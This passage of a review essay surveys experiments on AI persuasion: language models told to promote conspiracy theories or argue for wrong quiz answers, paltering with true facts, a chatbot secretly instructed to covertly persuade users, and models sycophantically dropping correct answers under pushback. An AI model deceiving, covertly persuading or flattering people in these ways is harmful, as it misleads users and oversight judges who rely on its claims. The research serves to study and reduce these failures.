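Under the truth constraint, the AI failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. A review of 60 of these conversations found that it had often started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where it failed to promote the theory. Where it did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. Of the roughly 7.3 points lost between the second and third experiments, about 4.3 therefore came from the AI having a weaker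 case and about 3 from the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory.

If we set aside the conversations in which the AI changed sides, and compare only theories it would have been willing to promote, debunking was ahead by 3.1 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The researchers also recruited the second and third groups separately, and the third was about eleven years younger on average. There is good evidence that the instruction protected people from being misled, but weaker evidence that listeners find true facts much more persuasive when they support a true conclusion. The instruction protected people by limiting what the AI could say, so they didn't have to get better at spotting false claims.

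OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, behaved as if it already had such a constraint, although its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models mostly followed their instructions.

### Misleading with true facts

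Some of the promoting effect remained because true statements can support a false conclusion. An AI arguing that aircraft spread chemicals to control people can truthfully say that governments have paid for cloud seeding and that jet exhaust contains pollutants. If it leaves out that the visible trails are mostly ice crystals, a listener who checks each statement will find nothing wrong. An advocate who shows only three favourable test results out of ten misleads in the same way, except that the listener here doesn't know how many results there are.

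*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models deceive. It distinguishes fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which technically true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead paltering. In each of the first three experiments, promoting a theory raised belief in it even in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Those conversations may have been about theories with more true facts to draw on, so the results don't isolate the effect of accuracy, but they do show that an AI can promote a theory without many falsehoods.

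A rule against false statements may stop only some deception, and could have side effects. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model of communication in which a sender bears one cost for making untrue statements and another for leaving the receiver with a false belief. Raising the first cost makes the sender's messages less biased, but also less precise. The law also treats false statements and deception separately. Perjury can depend on whether a statement was literally false, while under consumer protection law a seller can mislead by leaving something out.

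Persuaders who are free to make false claims rarely limit themselves to misleading true ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, analysed 3,563 conversations in which a human or an AI argued for an assigned answer, and found misleading statements without false ones in only 1.4%. Human coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Anyone who stops an AI from making false claims may therefore have to watch for misleading true ones, which people find harder to recognise.

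### What makes political persuasion work

Most political positions aren't true or false, but the claims people make to support them often are. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes an AI more persuasive about politics and whether it becomes less accurate as a result. They instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

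Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, moving people by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Giving the model information about the individual listener added only about 0.4 points, although many people fear that kind of tailoring most. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive.

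The training that developers do after this first stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and presumably of similar size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would change a person's mind most, and had the AI send that reply. This made two open models more persuasive by 2.3 points on average. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

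These gains mostly came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Choosing the most persuasive replies reduced accuracy too, though only by 2.2 points.

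Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would also make more claims per conversation (22.5 compared with 5.6), and more of them would be inaccurate (30% compared with 16%), so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to nearly seven. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later.

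These results don't show that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that making more inaccurate ones increased persuasion. They therefore suspect that the errors are a by-product of producing so many claims.

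In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, forbidding the AI to make up facts cut the share of false claims by 17 points and made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The topics may explain the difference. An AI arguing about housing or taxation can usually find real facts for either side, so invented ones add little, but an AI arguing that the Moon landing was faked soon runs out of real facts.

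### Paid quiz-takers

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure how much a persuader helps or harms people's accuracy. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz of trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some of the 888 quiz-takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another person, who earned money for persuading them. The study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz-takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

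People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% or lowered it to 62.4%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with a truthful persuader and 57.8% with a deceptive one.

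Deceptive Claude lowered quiz-takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.2 points by which truthful Claude raised it. But people who score 70% alone have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Truthful Claude's gain was 41% of the 29.8 points that people missed alone, while deceptive Claude's loss was 22% of the 70.2 points they scored alone. These are net figures for separate groups, but they suggest that people corrected wrong answers at nearly twice the rate they abandoned right ones. By that measure, the quiz-takers distinguished true from false to some extent, perhaps because they already knew some of the answers.

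Averaged over both assignments, quiz-takers who talked with Claude were right 68.8% of the time, slightly less often than those who worked alone (70.2%). Those who talked with human persuaders also averaged 70.2%. The persuaders knew which answer was correct but argued for the wrong one half the time, so quiz-takers would have done about as well by ignoring them.

Claude may have been more persuasive than humans partly because it sounded certain. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". When Liu and colleagues analysed features of language together, only the use of such words clearly helped to explain Claude's lead, and it explained less than a fifth of it. Counting words is a crude way to measure conviction, so this result is tentative.

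An older experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), had people rate news headlines before and after an AI classified them as true or false and explained why. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, for true and false headlines alike. The researchers thought deceptive explanations might be more novel or emotional. Another possible reason is that people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their ratings when an honest AI agrees with them.

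### When being right helps people resist

The results of these experiments differ on whether true claims are easier to argue for, and participants' initial confidence explains much of the difference. Jones and colleagues used 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, that people working alone answered correctly about half the time. Participants rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (complete certainty), then discussed some of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

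Across the pooled conversations in which an AI disagreed with a participant and had no track record that gave away the answer, the AI won 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one. Nearly all of this advantage came from confident participants. The AI's success rate was about one percentage point higher with the true answer when a participant's confidence was 50, and about 17 points higher when it was 90.

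Confident people were harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50 to 90, the AI's estimated chance of changing a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its chance of changing a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%. This may be because confident people who are right have knowledge they can use to find the flaw in a false argument, while those who are wrong have nothing comparable to use against a true one.

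This fits the near-equal effects in the conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, which corresponds to a confidence of 50 or less on the scale that Jones and colleagues used. So all these participants were in the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for the truth. People who were sure the Moon landing happened might have resisted the AI promoting the conspiracy theory much better.

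True answers had an advantage partly because the AI persuader sometimes gave up on false ones. It abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where that answer was false, and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Without such cases, the overall advantage was weaker and could be due to chance, but the difference between confident and unsure participants remained. The newer model in the last experiment, GPT-5, never gave up in 702 conversations, so listeners can't count on a persuader to abandon a false answer.

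That experiment also compared AI with human advisers. Humans convinced people of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33% of the time, while the AI did so 78% and 63% of the time. If an adviser is equally likely to argue for a true answer or a false one, a listener who has been convinced should put the chance that the answer is right at 66% if the adviser was human and 55% if it was the AI. The study was too small to be sure that humans and AI differ in this way. If they do, people who have learned from ordinary conversation how much to trust a persuasive argument will trust an AI's arguments too much.

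People were worst at defending false answers they didn't believe, succeeding only 26% of the time. Listeners may benefit when other people struggle to argue for something they don't believe, but they lose that benefit when they talk with a fluent AI.

Other results also suggest that listeners didn't respond mainly to the quality of arguments. The AI used mathematics more often when defending true answers, but using it didn't predict success. Flattery did predict it, even when the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

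### Trusting a stated fact

The experiments suggest that people who are unsure of an answer don't distinguish well between arguments for true claims and arguments for false ones when the persuader may invent facts. The equal effects on conspiracy beliefs don't establish that listeners are irrational, because whether they should have changed their beliefs less depends on how honest they had reason to think the persuader was.

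Suppose a listener thinks a theory is 50% likely to be true, and an AI tells her that a declassified document supports it. Such a document would exist 60% of the time if the theory were true and 10% of the time if it were false. An honest AI mentions the document only if it exists, while a dishonest one mentions it whether or not it exists. If she is 90% sure that the AI is honest, her confidence in the theory should rise to 77%. If she thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, it should rise to 59%, and if she is sure that the AI is dishonest, it should stay at 50%. She can't inspect the document during the conversation, so how much her confidence should rise depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks the AI is to be honest.

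Someone who has mostly received accurate answers from chatbots may reasonably start near the first of these cases. If she then believes an invented document, her update is warranted even though the information is false. Participants quickly reversed their views after being corrected, as we would expect if they had relied on the AI's facts and then learned that those facts were false, though some may have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. People who trusted AI more also moved further in both directions, which is reasonable if their trust was well founded, but very gullible people would do the same.

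The participants did have some reason for doubt. The consent form for the conspiracy experiments stated that information in the study might not be accurate, and the quiz-takers knew that their partner might not help them. Jones and colleagues told people that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. But these warnings didn't include how often to expect a false claim. To tell whether participants discounted the persuader's claims enough, researchers would have to ask each person how reliable they expected the persuader to be and compare the answer with how much that person's belief changed.

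Listeners might do better by learning from experience which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this by having each participant discuss five questions with the same AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In one experiment, it used the fifth conversation to try to talk participants out of a correct answer they were very sure of. When participants had seen the right answer after each conversation, the AI succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

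Participants without feedback often rejected the AI's false arguments, yet went on trusting it as much as before. In the first four conversations of that experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. The quiz-takers in the study by Liu and colleagues seem to have learned more. After they had stayed highly confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They had ten questions instead of five, and perhaps more chances to catch the AI arguing for something they knew to be false. Someone judging an AI's work in a field they don't know well will have few such chances, and often nobody can tell them the right answer afterwards.

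## What happens to a belief during and after the conversation

The fourth test follows a person's belief through the conversation and for weeks or months afterwards, on the idea that agreement produced by pressure should disappear when the pressure does. It matters when a change fades as well as whether it does, because mere compliance should disappear in the first answer the person gives in private, while forgetting usually takes longer.

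### Ratings after every message

Most of the experiments described so far measured belief once before the conversation and once after it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured it after every message, using a web platform called PersuasionTrace. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued against each participant's view of a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". In the standard version, GPT-5 sent four messages within ten minutes, and participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 after each one.

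The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how belief changed over time. In 44 of them, belief barely moved and ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40, it shifted sharply early on, moved partway back, and ended about 44 points closer. The average change across all 84 was about 23 points, which describes neither group. Each person's before-and-after ratings would also have shown who barely moved, but not the early shift and partial return.

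Of two people who both end up 20 points from where they started, one may have moved five points with each new reason, while the other moved 40 points after the first message and then went halfway back after thinking of objections. Repeated ratings could help to tell whether such movements were warranted, because a listener who follows Bayes' rule should move when a message contains a new reason but not when it restates an old one. Moore and colleagues didn't compare individual messages with changes in ratings this way. They scored messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority, then related the average scores for the whole conversation to the total change in belief. In 32 conversations, more appeals to authority went with smaller changes, and the same was true of 750 earlier debates from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Logic and emotion had no clear association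 with the size of the change in either set, although people in the group that moved a lot had tended to hear more emotional messages.

The partial return may partly reflect how the group was selected. A group selected for large shifts will include some people who gave a careless high or low rating early on, and their next ratings will tend to be less extreme even if their beliefs haven't changed. Moore and colleagues also warn that asking the same question repeatedly may change the answers, for example by encouraging people to keep them stable.

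They then built a simulated listener to imitate these paths. It uses a Bayesian network, which links beliefs so that a change in one alters the others according to rules of probability. If the listener's belief that short videos reduce people's attention span grows stronger, so does its belief that social media make people stupid. A language model divides each message into claims, each claim slightly strengthens or weakens the relevant beliefs, and a language model then writes the listener's reply. When another model judged how human the results looked, the simulated listener scored 81 out of 100, real participants scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65. The network was only marginally better at predicting where people with similar initial beliefs would end up.

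Moore and colleagues wanted the Bayesian model to reproduce human behaviour, including its faults, so they made some simulated listeners especially susceptible to emotion and others to authority. Despite its name, the model therefore doesn't indicate how far participants should have moved. A person whose belief matched the model's at every step could still have capitulated.

### Arguing back

What listeners say between messages may also affect how far their beliefs move. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI chatbot and others they were talking to another participant. In both cases a language model wrote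 the replies, which were meant to change their minds.

People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as effectively hard-coded, or thought it couldn't really hold an opinion. Because they saw little point in arguing, they didn't come up with the reasons that would have strengthened their original view.

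Further experiments support this. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. Tomaino also reports that the AI lost its advantage when participants received a single message they couldn't reply to. If participants had simply trusted the AI more than a stranger, the AI's single message should still have persuaded them more than a stranger's.

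*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no clear difference between an AI and a supposed human expert, which may be compatible with this. An expert who debunks conspiracy theories probably seems about as unlikely to change their mind as a chatbot, while a fellow participant with views on morning exercise seems easier to win over.

Since the replies came from the same model, the two groups in Tomaino's experiments should have changed their views by about the same amount, unless they had good reason to think one source better informed. At least one group therefore probably changed too much or too little, but it is hard to say which. Looking for objections is a way to check an argument, but people defending a position mostly look for reasons on their own side, and can argue themselves out of a change of mind that the evidence supports. Resistance can also preserve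 mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against people's economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased.

### Months after a conversation on the doorstep

Some of the best evidence on lasting change comes from conversations between people. In deep canvassing, volunteers knock on doors and spend much of the conversation asking people about their own experiences. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied 56 canvassers in Miami who talked to voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this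 resembled what transgender people go through.

Canvassed voters' feelings towards transgender people became about 10 points warmer on a standard survey scale. The 501 voters who came to the door received follow-up surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and the canvassed group was more accepting each time. The researchers presented these as rounds of a general university opinion survey and included dozens of unrelated questions. Voters had little reason to answer as the canvasser would have liked, so the result is hard to explain as compliance. Compliance is harder to rule out in many AI experiments, because participants can tell that the survey measuring their belief is part of the same study as the conversation.

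Studies differ greatly in how much of the initial effect lasts. In Miami, the canvassed group's lead in support for a law against discrimination was 0.36 points after six weeks and 0.30 after three months, on a scale from −3 to +3. About five-sixths of the six-week lead therefore remained, although both figures are imprecise. The drop in conspiracy beliefs was still present after two months (Costello and colleagues, 2024), but only about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect on political views remained after one month (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, argue that conversations between supporters of opposing parties can make them dislike each other less, but that this usually doesn't last.

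It isn't obvious which part of a deep canvassing conversation makes the change last. Broockman and Kalla designed theirs to make people think actively, because laboratory studies had linked effortful thinking to lasting change, but they didn't test whether active thinking made the change last. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) came closer to an answer, with three further experiments covering 6,869 voters. In the first, on immigration, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, and listened without judging them, reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary).

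Kalla and Broockman chose stories partly because earlier research suggested that people listen to stories less critically than to arguments and argue back less. So the lasting change depended on a technique meant to lower resistance. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, most of the effect disappeared when the AI couldn't use facts. This may be because a conspiracy theory is a factual claim, while hostility towards a group often isn't. Stories can also contain evidence, since someone who knows no immigrants may learn from a story what their lives are like. We can't tell from four months of persistence whether the stories gave voters a reason to change their minds or only made them less inclined to object.

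### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In all these studies, the researchers or canvassers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot largely for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the normal chatbot. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

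Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval that just reaches zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the final survey had been a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested discussion topics to the platform. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

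But rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people whom the covert arguments did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. There was little sign that repetition wore people down. The third of the covert group whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. People should respond this way to a source that keeps making the same point, although even the group that heard more arguments averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations.

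Timing may have widened the gap as well. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks before they were surveyed. Among those who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14. When the researchers widened the window to a week, it fell to 0.087. The effect seems to fade, but these figures don't establish that, because people who happened to talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from the rest.

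A side experiment gives a better measure of fading. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented a positive view of it or weighed its good and bad sides. The positive version made opinions 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22 in three weeks, still three times the covert effect on the people it reached.

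Laboratory experiments may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a persuasive conversation does, at least at first, but they don't show how often such conversations will happen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had already cautioned that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than laboratory persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and holds that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. The field experiment supports this for covert attempts to persuade users on a subject they seldom raise. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for its opinion.

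Noticing an attempt at persuasion also doesn't seem to prevent it from working. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Those who had the open conversation were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their views shifted ten times as much.

Judges in an oversight scheme are in much the same position as people in the open conversation, because their job is to hear the AI's arguments. Fading doesn't protect the scheme either, because a verdict that goes into training the same day affects the model even if the judge returns to the old opinion by the following month.

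### Whether a lasting change was a warranted one

A belief can last without having been warranted. In the side experiment, opinions of social media remained more favourable three weeks after people had heard a deliberately one-sided case. A listener who believes an invented document has no more reason to change her mind a month later than if the document were real. Nobody knows how long the conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues created would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away. People may also keep a new opinion because they have told others about it and want to be consistent.

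A warranted change can fade, too. Suppose the listener who saw three favourable test results out of ten has good reason to think someone drew them at random, and so moves from 40% to 69%. If six weeks later she has forgotten the results but remembers checking them and finding them convincing, she can reasonably stay near 69%. If she has forgotten the whole conversation, she will probably return to 40%, although she was right to move at the time. If she has since learned that the other seven results were unfavourable, she should end up well below 40%. A survey after six weeks would record the last two cases as effects that didn't last.

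The Miami study includes an example of influence that faded even though it didn't depend on an audience. In the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla showed voters one of three television advertisements attacking laws like the antidiscrimination law. The voters watched alone and answered online, so they had nobody to please. Support for the law dropped in both groups, but by the three-month survey it had returned to where it was before the advertisement.

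Persistence is still some evidence that a change was warranted. If 60% of warranted changes lasted two months and 40% of unwarranted ones did, learning that a change had lasted would raise the chance that it was warranted from 50% to 60%. But nobody has measured those percentages, and if people hold on to a moving story longer than to a statistic, persistence could even be evidence that a change was unwarranted. A follow-up is more useful for ruling out compliance, provided that people don't connect it with the original conversation.

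### Better signs than persistence

A stronger sign is that the person can give the reason for the change. Nearly everyone whom Trouche and colleagues persuaded about the Linda puzzle could do this, but the researchers asked straight away. Asking a month later would show whether people had kept the reason or only the conclusion. Even then, someone may remember a bad reason or make up a good one afterwards.

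Another sign is that the person can apply the reason to a related question. Trouche and colleagues tested this with new puzzles soon after the discussion, and researchers have also used related questions after debates between AI systems. This is harder to test with opinions, which have no solution to carry over, but a change in one belief should usually show up in the beliefs that support it. If an argument about attention spans convinced someone that social media make people stupid, she should also have become more confident that social media reduce attention spans. Moore and colleagues asked 76 participants about such supporting beliefs before and after the conversation, but they used the answers to evaluate their simulated listeners, not to find out which participants had changed their minds for a reason.

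Unclear wording in a survey can also hide the link between a change in attitude and support for a related policy. In the first two follow-ups in Miami, canvassed voters were more accepting of transgender people than the comparison group, but no more supportive of the law against discrimination. A difference in support appeared only when the survey explained the word "transgender", which Broockman and Kalla suspected many people in the comparison group hadn't understood.

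Both signs are also too strict for people who change their minds because of a reliable report. The woman who trusted her colleague's report about the atlas can say why she changed her mind, but she has learned nothing that would help her with another pair of cities.

The most informative sign would be that a person resists a baseless challenge to the new belief but responds to good evidence against it. Broockman and Kalla tested something like the resistance. After the attack advertisements, which relied on stereotypes, canvassed voters were still 0.40 points more supportive of the law than the others. They describe persistence and resistance to attack as signs of strong attitude change, but a person who ignores all evidence would show both too. Costello and colleagues tested the response to evidence, and their corrections reversed the new conspiracy beliefs. Neither experiment compared the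 two kinds of challenge. To do so, researchers could return after a few weeks and give half the participants a bare denial of their new belief and the other half good evidence against it. People who had changed their minds for a reason should move much further in response to the evidence than to the denial.

Moore and colleagues built a persuader that only repeats, in every turn, that the claim is true or that it is false. They tested it on simulated listeners, not people. Their Bayesian listener moved less in response to it than to GPT-5's arguments, but two listeners played by ordinary language models moved more. In one case, this repetition moved one of those two by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

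## How language models respond to pushback and to evidence

Users dispute language models' answers, and a model that drops a correct answer because a user objected leaves that user worse off than if they had not objected. Models also serve as judges, and one that gives in too easily can pass errors on to the systems it helps train.

Researchers can put the same question to the same model many times and change only the message that follows. In this respect, models are easier to test than people, because someone who has heard an argument can't return to the state they were in before hearing it.

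### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user beyond what the evidence supports. Many early tests measured it by challenging a model's answers and counting how often they changed. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a result in which simple follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers and reduced performance by 17%. The drop in performance means many changes were harmful, but the count also includes mistakes that the models corrected. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticize the SycEval benchmark for this, because it labels any change after a rebuttal as sycophancy.

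Newer definitions are narrower. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a model that reverses a correct or well-reasoned position because the user pushed back without offering new information, arguments or context.

It helps to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then told them that the user believed the opposite of each answer. The models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. Since about 60% of their answers were right without pushback, they abandoned roughly 32% of their right answers and corrected roughly 15% of their wrong ones. (The exact figures are uncertain, because the two shares imply a loss of 13 points in accuracy,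 but Jittham reports a loss of 6.3.) Because the models received only a bare objection, these rates don't show whether they would respond to a good reason.

### Pressure and evidence in separate messages

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested both responses in four small open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered a question without feedback. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure people and works, claims to verify, and mathematical word problems.

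The researchers then sent a second message. They tested how often a model gave up right answers by having the user name a wrong one without giving reasons: "I think the answer is …. Are you sure?" They tested how often it corrected wrong answers by supplying a reference note that supported the right one, such as the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

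| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers after a bare objection more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 distinguished bare objections from evidence much better, but it also made the fewest corrections.

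Some of these abandoned answers are not clear cases of capitulation. Llama-3.1 gave up 91% of its correct answers when verifying claims, but it had initially been right about only 63% of the claims. A model with that record has some reason to defer to a user who knows the subject. However, nothing in the message suggested that this user did, and the model also gave up 87% of its correct answers to word problems, which it could have worked out again.

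### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues next trained the models on pairs of responses, making one response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, another favoured correcting a wrong answer when given evidence, and a third combined the first two.

Training models only to resist pressure often made them resist corrections too. The worst case was Llama-3.1 on claim verification. Its abandonment rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its correction rate fell by 53.7 points after a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the note. Training only on corrections could make a model more likely to change its answer in response to both corrections and pressure. On word problems, it raised Llama-3.1's correction rate by 15 points and its abandonment rate by 11.7 points.

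However, training a model to resist pressure does not always make it less likely to accept corrections. On questions about obscure people and works, this training cut Llama-3.1's abandonment rate by 41.9 points while its correction rate rose by 9.6. Some of the reported trade-offs involve losses of three points or less. The training failed in a different way on Qwen3, making it yield more to pressure on all four sets of questions.

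Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 pairings of model and question set. On the question set where Llama-3.1 had lost about 50 points of useful updating, combined training still reduced abandonment by 26.4 points and made corrections slightly more frequent than before. Much of that loss seems to have come from training data that contained no good reasons to change an answer.

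Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had tried this kind of balance two years earlier in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They had two models argue about trivia questions and checked which of several possible replies at each turn led to more right answers later. They then trained models to prefer those replies, whether that meant holding firm or conceding. Before this training, persuasive misinformation succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 61% of the time. That rate fell to 15% after training only to resist and 23% after balanced training, and rose to 86% after training only to accept.

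Training models only to resist persuasion scores best on tests of misinformation alone, but it made them resist too much on a test where they should have accepted half the messages. Balanced training raised average accuracy on that test from 49% to 64% across three models. It also stopped Llama-3.1-70B from losing accuracy when a user doubted its answers. Before training, such doubt had cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%.

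Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced models changed their answers mainly when they already gave the proposed alternative a high probability and their own answer a low one. This is a sensible way to treat an unsupported assertion. It would work less well when someone has a good argument for an answer that the model initially gives a low probability.

### Shared components

Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence may be hard to separate partly because the same parts of a model produce both. Language models contain neurons, which are small computing units, and attention heads, which move information between words. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributed when a message shifted a model towards or away from the right answer. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding, depending on the model, were also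 among the 50 most important for updating. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in broadly similar directions.

The researchers compared both messages with a conversation that had no second message, so some of the overlap may come from receiving a second message, whatever it says.

Shapira and colleagues ran a stronger test by disabling parts of two small models. They searched for weights (the numbers a model learns in training) whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely while barely affecting ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in every ten million weights. The models then deferred to users less, even on new questions and with new wording. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when those sources would have corrected a mistake.

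The models' scores on reading, factual knowledge and programming stayed close to the originals, and they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in a prompt, so they had not become worse at everything. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights it selected were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights. Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, which explains why training against one can damage the other, but because the overlap is only partial, it may be possible to change them separately.

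### Frontier models and credible sources

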